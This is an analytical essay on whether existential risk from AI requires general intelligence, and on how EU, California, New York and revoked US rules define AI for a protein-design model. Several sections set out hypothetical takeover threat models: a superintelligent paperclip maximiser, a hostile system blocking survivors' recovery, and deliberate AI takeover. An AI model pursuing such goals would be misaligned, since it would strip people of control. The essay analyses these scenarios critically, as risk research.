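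Many systems have one or two of these properties. A protein-design model is highly competent in its field but has little autonomy or generality. A chatbot that only answers questions is general but acts only when prompted. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine with all three at the level of the most capable people could replace them completely instead of assisting them.

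He expects the combination to be dangerous even if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want. A few companies could use such machines to take over most economic activity, or a country might go to war to stop a rival from building them. He thinks nobody could control the machines if they went on to improve themselves, because nobody could understand or predict them.

Aguirre therefore recommends building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable but does not combine high levels of all three properties. He wants strict legal liability for harm from systems that do combine them, and wants developers of more limited systems to be protected from this liability. He says tools would still be disruptive, but their risks are ones "we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies".

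This comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear weapons are also a powerful technology that people govern, and Aguirre cites their control as a model. A protein-design model may also stop being just a tool if someone connects it to an AI agent, which supplies the autonomy and generality it lacks. The model's developer may never find out. Aguirre's argument gives a good reason to treat systems that combine these traits as especially dangerous, but he doesn't claim that systems without the combination are harmless.

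### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument for existential risk from AI contains a mistake about the word "intelligence". They set out the argument as follows:

- Premise 1: People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- Premise 2: A mind could have any goal at all, however intelligent it was.
- Conclusion: Humanity therefore faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

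They call Premise 1 the singularity claim. Turing made a version of it in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and eventually take control. Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles on a graph, with a possible mind at almost every point. One of these minds is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the world, including its people, into paperclips.

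Müller and Cannon believe the argument fails because "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. They take Premise 1 to be about general intelligence, the intelligence of a mind that has all our cognitive abilities, but better ones, because they think only such a mind would escape our control. They take Premise 2 to be about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two read that way.

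They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them. A person brought up to care only about paperclips might decide this was a silly way to live. A mind that greatly exceeds ours should be at least as good at such reflection, so we would need a new argument that it would keep its goal.

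If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful instead, because of the chess program's problem. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would have to think like the general. But if it can work out that it will never win at chess while switched off, it is hard to see why it would not go on to ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

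Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. Believers in the standard argument expect it to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

They consider two further ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that no goal is really better than any other, so the machine has nothing to realise, but they think anyone who relies on this claim should state it and defend it. The other is to suppose that the machine might know its goal was wrong and not care. This is possible, but the argument would then depend on a claim about motivation and no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

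Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, though they admit they could be wrong. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Can a machine question its own goal?

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no separate kind of intelligence that Premise 1 could refer to.

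Häggström agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could think about its goal. Suppose it wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by the one it still holds, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep making paperclips. He expects such a machine to change its goal only in special situations. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser switched to preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

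The thoughts AlphaGo+++ lacks may be ones it can't consider, or ones it considers and rejects. Häggström points out that a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the program, then it's false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so the program can understand that claim and still reject it.

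This explains how a machine could consider means beyond the game board without changing its goals. People sometimes do the same. A fraudster may study every side of a scheme, including his victims' feelings and the moral case against him, and still want the money. So Müller and Cannon haven't shown that thinking broadly must change one's goals.

But Häggström's reply assumes that "better" has no meaning beyond what the machine already wants. He admits that most of his reasoning would fail if three disputed claims in philosophy were all true, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

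- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
- Any such mind that discovers them will act on them.

He also admits some circularity. When a biologist asked why the maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal, he answered that a machine which did so had never been a paperclip maximiser. This answer assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend. Today's AI systems get their goals, if they have any, from training, and it's unclear how stable or definite those goals are.

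Even the Tall Order might not save us. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this might rearrange all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he thinks this uncertainty lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it's true, and that it has a 30% chance of being true. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. He concludes only that the risk is above zero, which is a weak claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend orthogonality as a bare theoretical possibility and then rely on it as if it made hostile AI likely. Häggström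 says he doesn't mean a tiny risk, and puts existential risk from AI at roughly 10% over the next hundred years. But he gives his reasons for that figure in a separate book, and the figure doesn't follow from his reply to Müller and Cannon.

Some of this dispute comes from two meanings of "general": a mind can be capable in many fields, or it can be able to question its own goals. Häggström gives good reasons to think that a dangerous machine needn't revise its goals, but his paperclip maximiser still has to understand factories, people and rival machines. Müller and Cannon's chess example shows that a program confined to a board can't take over anything. Both papers therefore support the view that a takeover would require capability in many fields.

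### Winning where it matters

A system can defeat people by beating them in one field if that field decides the outcome. In Critch and Krueger's example, a virus kills its host by beating only the immune system. A narrow system could likewise succeed if its effects spread before people could use their other abilities, or if people had no good defence outside that field.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject the idea that danger simply increases with intelligence. They separate cognitive ability from four other things that affect what a system can do:

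- Agency is how far the system chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task.
- Resources include computing power, data, money and tools.
- Authority is the power to make decisions for a person or organisation.
- Coordination is how the system's actions combine with those of people, institutions and other systems.

A mediocre system that a government lets decide who receives welfare payments may have far more influence than a brilliant one that only proves theorems nobody acts on. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people can supply what a system lacks. A model with no tools can still cause harm if someone follows its advice, and a system with little autonomy can help a malicious user who makes all the plans.

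Their discussion of off switches weakens the claim that people can always work around a narrow system. Switching it off works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach all the parts involved, and won't cause something worse by stopping it. None of these conditions depends on whether the system resists.

However, Sienicki and Sienicki say clearly that this doesn't demonstrate that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential outcome. Their paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities. It does offer a useful way to divide the total risk:

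P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

- E is any of the three permanent outcomes.
- C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part.
- Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if such a catastrophe happens.
- The last term covers existential outcomes that don't involve a catastrophe, such as a slow loss of control.

The formula helps to show where generality matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 95% chance (Q) of not leading to a permanent outcome. It adds 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, to the total. Now suppose a hostile general system causes an equally likely and equally destructive catastrophe, but then interferes with the survivors' recovery, lowering Q to 50%. This catastrophe adds 5%, ten times as much.

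A narrow system may be able to start a catastrophe but be much worse than a general one at making it permanent. A faulty program that shut down power grids wouldn't try to stop engineers from restarting them, but a system with broad abilities and a reason to stop them might. This difference matters less if the initial damage is so great that survivors couldn't recover even without interference.

### Many services, no single mind

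Breadth could also come from combining many narrow systems. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon cite, calls this "comprehensive AI services". Drexler describes a large and growing collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, including some that help develop new services. Together, they could eventually do everything people expect from an AGI, without any single system that has broad abilities and pursues its own long-term goals.

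For example, a drug company might use one service to design a molecule, another to plan the clinical trial and a third to prepare the application to regulators. None of them could run the company alone, but together with a service that passed work between them, they might do most of what its staff do now.

Whether this counts against the need for generality depends on what we count as the system. Each service is narrow, but the collection is general, and under Critch and Krueger's definition the whole collection would count as one AI system. The example shows that an existential risk might not require any single service to be general, but it doesn't settle whether the risk requires broad ability somewhere.

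Aguirre also proposes combining tools into larger systems, provided that people continue to oversee them. A person can check the work each time it moves from one service to another. But each check takes time and money, so competing companies have a reason to remove checks. If they remove enough, the collection of services could come close to having all three properties that worry Aguirre, even though nobody decided to build an AGI. A regulator who tested each service separately might not notice the change.

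### Harm that builds up

Most accounts of existential risk describe a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Ord's wording would exclude such a process by definition, even if it ended just as badly.

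Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 that combines several problems, none of which would destroy civilisation by itself. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

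Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Weakened financial markets collapse and riots follow. People don't trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order and are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society that was not already weakened might have recovered from the same attack.

The two hypotheses differ in where the damage starts and how it spreads:

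| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| Spread | Rapid, through nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Path to catastrophe | Fast, with little to slow it down | Slow, with partial recoveries, until a shock causes collapse |

A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the term fits Kasirzadeh's scenario well. The polycrisis argument is that an AI system could matter mainly by making existing problems, such as wars, inequality or distrust, harder to manage. Nobody could then identify one AI system as the cause of the disaster.

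Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but the world recovered from most of that disruption. She still needs to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even a very long disruption may not be permanent.

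She also accepts that it would be hard to track how so many small effects combine, but argues that this complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story. She proposes testing it with monitoring and computer simulations. Until someone does this work, the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible process without showing how likely it is.

The AI in her scenario isn't especially narrow, since the assistants that manipulate people hold conversations and make decisions in many areas of life. But most of the mechanisms would work with narrower systems. Face-recognition software can support mass surveillance, and a program that only recommends videos can spread misinformation. The scenario requires AI to affect many parts of society, which a large number of narrow systems could do together.

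### Four kinds of catastrophe

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different catastrophes in mind. Aguirre and Bostrom worry most about machines that escape human control, while the people who assess biological design tools worry about misuse. On the arguments so far, the role of generality depends on both the type of catastrophe and its scale:

| Type of catastrophe | Generality's role in serious harm | Generality's role in an existential outcome |
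|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Helpful | Helpful |
| Accident | Mostly irrelevant | Mostly irrelevant |
| Gradual loss of control | Irrelevant | Necessary for the systems taken together, but not for any one of them |
| Deliberate takeover | Helpful | Almost certainly necessary |

In misuse, a person supplies the goal and can supply many of the skills the AI lacks. An expert may need only a narrow tool, while an amateur may need a general-purpose model to run the tool and explain the laboratory work. Generality therefore increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. But even the worst attacks don't require it, since a team with the right skills could release a pandemic pathogen that a narrow tool had helped to design. Whether any pathogen could cause extinction depends on biology and public health, not on how general the tool was.

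An AI system can cause an accident without planning anything, and the damage depends mostly on how fast the system acts, how many copies share its faults and what it controls. A simple warning system that started a nuclear war by mistake would be as deadly as a sophisticated one. Generality can still increase exposure, because banks, hospitals and power companies may all use the same general-purpose model and suffer from the same fault. But a more general system might notice that a warning made no sense.

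Gradual loss of control is harder to classify. A city that can no longer run its traffic lights without a narrow program has lost some control, and this could cause serious harm. For humanity to lose all meaningful influence, AI would have to make most of the important decisions in government, business and war. That requires a very broad range of abilities, but they could be spread across thousands of separate systems. Kasirzadeh's slow collapse requires less breadth, because the systems only have to weaken society rather than run it.

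The case for generality is strongest for deliberate takeover. A system that tried to seize control would face opponents who could change their methods, so it would have to anticipate them in many fields or win before they could respond. An extremely fast replicator might win that quickly without much breadth. Otherwise, the system would need to understand people, technology and strategy well enough to plan against its opponents, which is close to what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness.

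Even a takeover would not require AGI, if AGI means matching people at nearly every cognitive task. A system that couldn't keep a musical beat would lose points on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test, but might still be able to break into computer networks, persuade officials and run factories. Anyone who waited for a perfect score before worrying about a takeover could therefore wait too long.

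## What do laws and official reports cover, and what do they miss?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already regulate AI without waiting for AGI. They mostly define AI broadly enough to include a protein-design model, but place their strictest safety duties on models that can do many different things. A specialised model can therefore count as AI in law without anyone having to test whether it is dangerous.

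### Definitions that mention neither people nor breadth

In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system to mean a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts or text. The older wording, which Krafft and colleagues recommended, covered only systems whose objectives people had set. The new definition dropped this condition, so it also covers systems that, in training, pick up goals nobody wrote down.

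The European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, uses nearly the same words in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, and a protein-design model satisfies them easily:

- The system is machine-based. The model runs on computers.
- It has some autonomy, meaning that it can produce an output nobody specified exactly. The user chooses a target, but the model works out the protein.
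- It may adapt after release. The word "may" makes this optional, so a model that stops learning after training still qualifies.
- It has objectives, which can be explicit or implicit.
- It infers how to generate its outputs.
- Its outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A new amino-acid sequence is content.
- Its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment. A laboratory can make the protein.

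No element compares the system with a person or requires it to do more than one job.

The European Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. This distinction helps in analyzing misuse. For example, the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used was intended to find medicines, but its objective was only to get a high score, even when that meant proposing poisons.

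### What counts as inferring

The EU AI Act uses the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. Recital 12, an introductory passage in the Act, excludes systems that run only on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages is not AI under the Act, because programmers wrote every step.

In the European Commission's reading, a spam filter infers because it learned to recognise spam from emails that people had labelled. The Commission counts this learning as part of inference, along with what the filter does when a new email arrives. It also gives the example of drug discovery systems that group chemical compounds by similarity to predict new treatments. Specialised models like these are well within the definition.

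The Commission also counts systems as AI if they don't learn from data but reason from knowledge people have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. Doctors supplied the rules, and the program combined them to reach a conclusion about a particular patient. It is hard to say exactly how this differs from following rules that people wrote, and the Commission doesn't draw a sharp boundary. It says that nobody can draw up a complete list of what is and isn't an AI system. Its guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

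### Thermostats and spreadsheets

Schuett objected that definitions of the OECD type are broad enough to cover trivial devices. An ordinary thermostat has most of the seven elements, since it is a machine, works unattended, has an objective and changes the temperature of a room. But it doesn't infer anything, because it just turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a number its owner chose. A thermostat that learned a family's habits and predicted when they would come home might well qualify.

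The European Commission places four groups of simple software outside the definition:

- Basic data processing includes ordinary spreadsheets, databases that sort customers by fixed criteria, and charts of past sales.
- Mathematical optimisation includes programs that speed up established calculations, such as physics simulations or the allocation of satellite bandwidth, even if they use some machine learning.
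- Classical heuristics include a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by rules, without learning from data.
- Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

This excludes spreadsheets, but some of the other exclusions are odd. The description of the excluded chess program roughly fits Deep Blue, so the computer that beat Kasparov might not count as AI, even though the same guidelines list search methods among AI techniques. The Commission also accepts that some of the optimisation programs infer, but excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of use as one sign of this, which is almost exactly what McCarthy complained about.

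More importantly for risk, the exclusions depend on how sophisticated the software is rather than what it can do. Knight Capital's order router lost over $460 million, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it followed rules that programmers had written. A lawmaker could fairly reply that financial regulators already had rules for it, but a risk analyst has less reason to exclude it.

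A better reply to the objection is that calling something AI doesn't have to impose duties. A traffic law can define vehicles broadly enough to include bicycles but require a licence only for cars. Similarly, the AI Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires some others to be transparent, for example by telling people they are talking to a machine. The European Commission says the "vast majority of systems" face no requirements under the Act. A spam filter can therefore count as AI without the Act requiring anything of its developer.

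Pairing a broad definition with a separate test for hazard seems right for risk analysis too. But a dangerous system can then meet the definition and still be missed if the test doesn't cover it. The Act's high-risk category covers AI in products such as medical devices, and in areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't list protein design. The Commission describes the Act's approach as a response to risks to fundamental rights and freedoms, which helps explain this selection.

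An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for the listed systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, including many biological design tools, and systems used only for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons and submarine trackers.

### How the EU measures generality

The AI Act has separate rules for a "general-purpose AI model", which Article 3(63) defines as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition requires breadth, but it doesn't require the model to match people at any of those tasks.

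Since this doesn't tell developers how much generality is significant, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative criterion. A model should normally count if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its training used more than 10²³ operations.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

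The amount of computation depends mainly on the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold of 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³). A model ten times as large would need a tenth as many tokens.

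The European Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²², a tenth of the later 10²³, according to a comparison in *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that its examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and non-profit researchers, and that it did not think such models should be covered.

It chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and believes no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video models are usually narrower but can still produce many kinds of picture. Output type is a reasonable way to predict breadth, but relying on it favours models whose output people can read or watch, which makes a model that writes only DNA harder to cover.

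The criterion isn't final in either direction. A model that meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count, while one that fails it can count if it is exceptionally broad. The Commission works through several models that it imagines were trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

- A model that only transcribes speech generates text, so it meets the criterion, but it is too narrow to count.
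- A model that only plays chess or video games doesn't generate language, images or video, and is also too narrow.
- A model of weather patterns or physical systems fails for the same reasons.

The Commission's web page *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* has a sentence in its summary that presents the criterion as sufficient. A developer who read only that sentence might not realise that there are exceptions.

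### Risks that only general models can have

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models for companies that build products with them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model as open source are often exempt from the documentation requirement.

The duties that matter most for catastrophic risk apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others.

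The European Commission describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under this definition, a specialised model can't pose a systemic risk, whatever it can do. If a protein-design model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm might be as large as any the EU AI Act is concerned with, but it wouldn't count as a systemic risk because the model isn't general-purpose. The definition excludes specialised models in advance, although only evidence could show how dangerous they are.

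### Could proteins be a language?

Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that the guidelines could already cover some biological models. ESM3-large, a large protein model, exceeds the computation threshold and generates amino-acid sequences, which the article proposes treating as a language. The guidelines mention natural language in their examples but don't explicitly limit the criterion to it.

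This argument is ingenious but not very convincing. The Commission chose language because of what models can do with it, and ESM3 can't use protein sequences to explain an idea or follow an argument. The guidelines also specify that text includes computer code and that audio includes speech, but they don't mention biological sequences, which the Commission could have added there.

The article's other argument is better. A model that fails the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally broad, and Epoch AI already lists ESM3 with general-purpose models in its database. But it is hard to decide which tasks are distinct. Predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein might be two tasks or two versions of one. The Commission considers a weather model narrow, even though it predicts many things, such as rain, wind and temperature. Nobody has provided a way to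 count tasks that would settle such cases.

Even if this argument succeeded, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations would still be well below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Its developer would have to produce documents, but wouldn't have to test whether the model could help design a toxin unless the Commission separately classified it as a systemic risk.

### Foundation models in California and New York

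California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines an AI model in terms close to the OECD's, then narrows that definition in two steps. A "foundation model" must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

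A protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fail at both steps. Its data are not broad, its developers did not design it for general output, and 10²⁴ is only a hundredth of the threshold. A model trained with much more computation would still fail because it would lack generality.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. A specialised tool that gave equally good or better assistance wouldn't count, because the definition covers only harm that involves a frontier model.

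New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's law, and it also focuses on frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains only specialised biological models could therefore operate in both states and be covered by neither law.

Thresholds for training computation may also miss general-purpose models that gain dangerous skills without a correspondingly large increase in that computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, explains that recent improvements have come increasingly from further training after the main stage and from extra computation each time someone uses a model. It also describes distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Some researchers have used distillation to produce highly capable models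 with as few as 1,000 examples.

The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". It happens when the proxy in a law never matched the law's goal well, or matches it less well as the technology changes. California's threshold could have both problems, because it was never a good measure of danger for biological models and may become a worse one for chatbots.

### A threshold made for biology

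The United States briefly had a lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Peppin et al. (2025) mention the lower threshold when discussing how governments have tried to address biological risks from AI.

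*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argues that rules written mainly for large language models may work less well for biological design tools, partly because these tools need less computing power. A single threshold for all models would either be so low that it included many harmless chatbots or so high that it missed the biological models. The order avoided this problem by making the threshold depend on the data a model was trained on.

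Most of the order's discussion of advanced AI concerned broad "foundation models", but its thresholds applied to "any model" that passed them. A protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have exceeded the biological threshold tenfold, however narrow it was.

The rule also had gaps. Models like the one Urbina and colleagues used learn from small molecules, not biological sequences, so the lower threshold wouldn't have applied to them. The rule wouldn't have covered a dangerous tool trained with less than 10²³ operations either. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding so much ordinary text to the training data that biological sequences no longer made up most of it. And the order mainly required companies to report what they were doing, not to make their models safe.

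### What the International AI Safety Report includes

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments backed an international scientific report on AI risk. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and its next edition in February 2026. All three focus on general-purpose AI.

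The interim report counts AI as general-purpose if it performs a wide variety of tasks within one field, such as structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules. The January 2025 edition does the same. It lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, alongside the chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as an example of the most advanced general-purpose AI. AlphaFold 3 can't write text, so generality in this sense clearly doesn't require anything like human breadth.

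Both editions focus on general-purpose AI, but state that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective". They give biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice as examples, and use evidence about narrow systems where it helps. They focus on general-purpose AI mainly because it has progressed fastest and its risks are less well understood. The interim report also cites limited time. Both leave autonomous weapons to other international discussions, and none of these reasons implies that narrow systems are safe.

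The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts biological models as general-purpose because people can adapt them to many tasks. For example, a model trained to predict protein structures can also predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules attach to them, and design small ring-shaped proteins. The models the report counts as general-purpose include AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, one of the models that King and colleagues used to write virus genomes.

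However, the same edition contrasts general-purpose AI with systems "specialised for one specific function or domain", where the January 2025 report had only "one specific function". Evo 2 is certainly specialised for one domain, so the new definition seems to exclude it, even though the edition explicitly includes it.

A report can also include biological models but give them little attention. The 2026 edition's summary of biological risks concentrates on systems that can give people details about pathogens and laboratory instructions, and on whether these systems could help novices. That description fits a chatbot much better than Evo 2.

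The definition of AI also changed. The interim report described AI as machine-based systems that achieve given goals or answer given questions. The January 2025 edition referred to tasks that "typically require human intelligence", which is close to Minsky's definition. The change had little practical effect because generality determined the scope, but it shows how easily a definition can return to using human intelligence as the standard.

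The January 2025 edition still counts a model as general-purpose after developers adapt it mainly for a small set of tasks. The definition would therefore include a chatbot retrained to process insurance claims, but not a program built from scratch to do the same job equally well. This is sensible if the retrained chatbot keeps some of its old abilities, since a user might find a way to use them.

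Other documents adopt the report's scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the report and states that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are "therefore out of scope". Because the Consensus is a list of research priorities, a scope chosen partly to keep the report manageable may now influence which dangers other people study.

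### One protein model under each definition

To compare the definitions, suppose a company sells access to a protein-design model that it trained mostly on protein sequences, using 10²⁴ operations. The model designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. With some adaptation, it can also predict how proteins interact. It can't produce sentences, pictures or video.

| Definition | Does it cover the model? | What decides it |
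|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | Yes | It "infers" how to generate outputs |
| EU AI Act, AI system | Yes, as part of a working product | The same condition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Probably not, but arguable | "Significant generality"; no language, images or video |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No, unless the Commission first accepts it as general-purpose and then adds it | Systemic risk is "specific" to general-purpose models; 10²⁵ operations |
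| California's SB 53, frontier model | No | "Designed for generality of output"; 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | 10²⁶ operations |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Yes | "Primarily biological sequence data"; 10²³ operations |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* | Probably | A wide variety of tasks "within specific domains" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Probably | "Sufficiently distinct tasks within a specific domain" |
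| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Probably | People can adapt it "for a variety of tasks" |

The model is the same in every row, so the answers differ only because the definitions do. The only American rule that would have covered it no longer exists. European law counts it as AI but probably doesn't require anyone to check it for dangerous uses. The scientific reports are more likely to include it, but they impose no duties.

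The answers would also change if the company connected the protein model to a chatbot that could run it. The chatbot might count as a frontier model under California law and as a model with systemic risk under EU law. In that case, its developer would have to consider what the chatbot could do with such tools, but the protein model's developer would still have no such duty.

### Why lawmakers ask for generality

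Lawmakers have several reasons to single out general-purpose models, and most of them are not about catastrophe. One is that many companies build products on a few models, and the European Commission explains that these companies need to understand a model to use it properly and meet their own legal duties. A company that builds a customer-service assistant can't easily find out how another firm trained the underlying model. This is a good reason to require documentation, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

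A stronger reason is that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model. Lawmakers can write a rule for braking systems because they know what brakes are for, but a model that writes poems, plans experiments and finds software flaws has too many possible uses, so the rule has to apply to the model itself. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that limiting a general-purpose system to a specific use can reduce the risk of unforeseen failures and misuse.

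But this justifies adding rules for general models, not leaving specialised ones without any. Self-driving cars need few new rules because road-safety authorities already regulate cars. Protein design models have no comparable authority, even though their dangerous uses are fairly easy to foresee.

Lawmakers also want rules that are easy to apply. The European Commission looked for conditions that are "simple to check", because many developers, some of them small, have to work out whether the law covers them. Computation and type of output are much easier to check than a list of abilities. But a developer also knows whether it trained a model mainly on biological sequences, so the revoked American threshold was about as easy to apply. Practicality is therefore a reason to use measurable features, but generality isn't one of them, so the Commission had to use computation and language as proxies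 for it.

The burden on science is the most serious reason for leaving biological models out. Most are made by universities, which have few lawyers, and usually for harmless or beneficial purposes. The number is also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found almost as many biological tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Requiring a full safety evaluation for each would delay a lot of useful research to catch a few dangerous tools.

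A computation threshold would exempt small laboratories, but it would also exempt any dangerous small model. A generality requirement has a similar weakness, because it excludes the tools that RAND rated Red along with thousands of harmless ones. Examining the few rated Red would not require regulating the whole group.

### Laws that don't need to define AI

Other laws may still apply to a protein model that AI laws don't cover. International treaties and national criminal laws forbid biological weapons, however they are designed. European law also requires permission before anyone releases a genetically modified organism into the environment.

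Rules on DNA synthesis come closer to controlling the models' outputs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes screening as the stage between an AI-designed sequence and physical DNA. A supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the sequence came from a chatbot, a protein model or a biologist, so these rules avoid disputes about intelligence, generality and computation. Screening can also catch a design from a model that its developer trained in secret.

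But DNA screening depends on recognising dangerous sequences, which is harder when the sequences are new. Microsoft's researchers found that AI-designed proteins got past existing screening software. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to order from a supplier. Screening also doesn't cover small toxic molecules, which chemists make without DNA.

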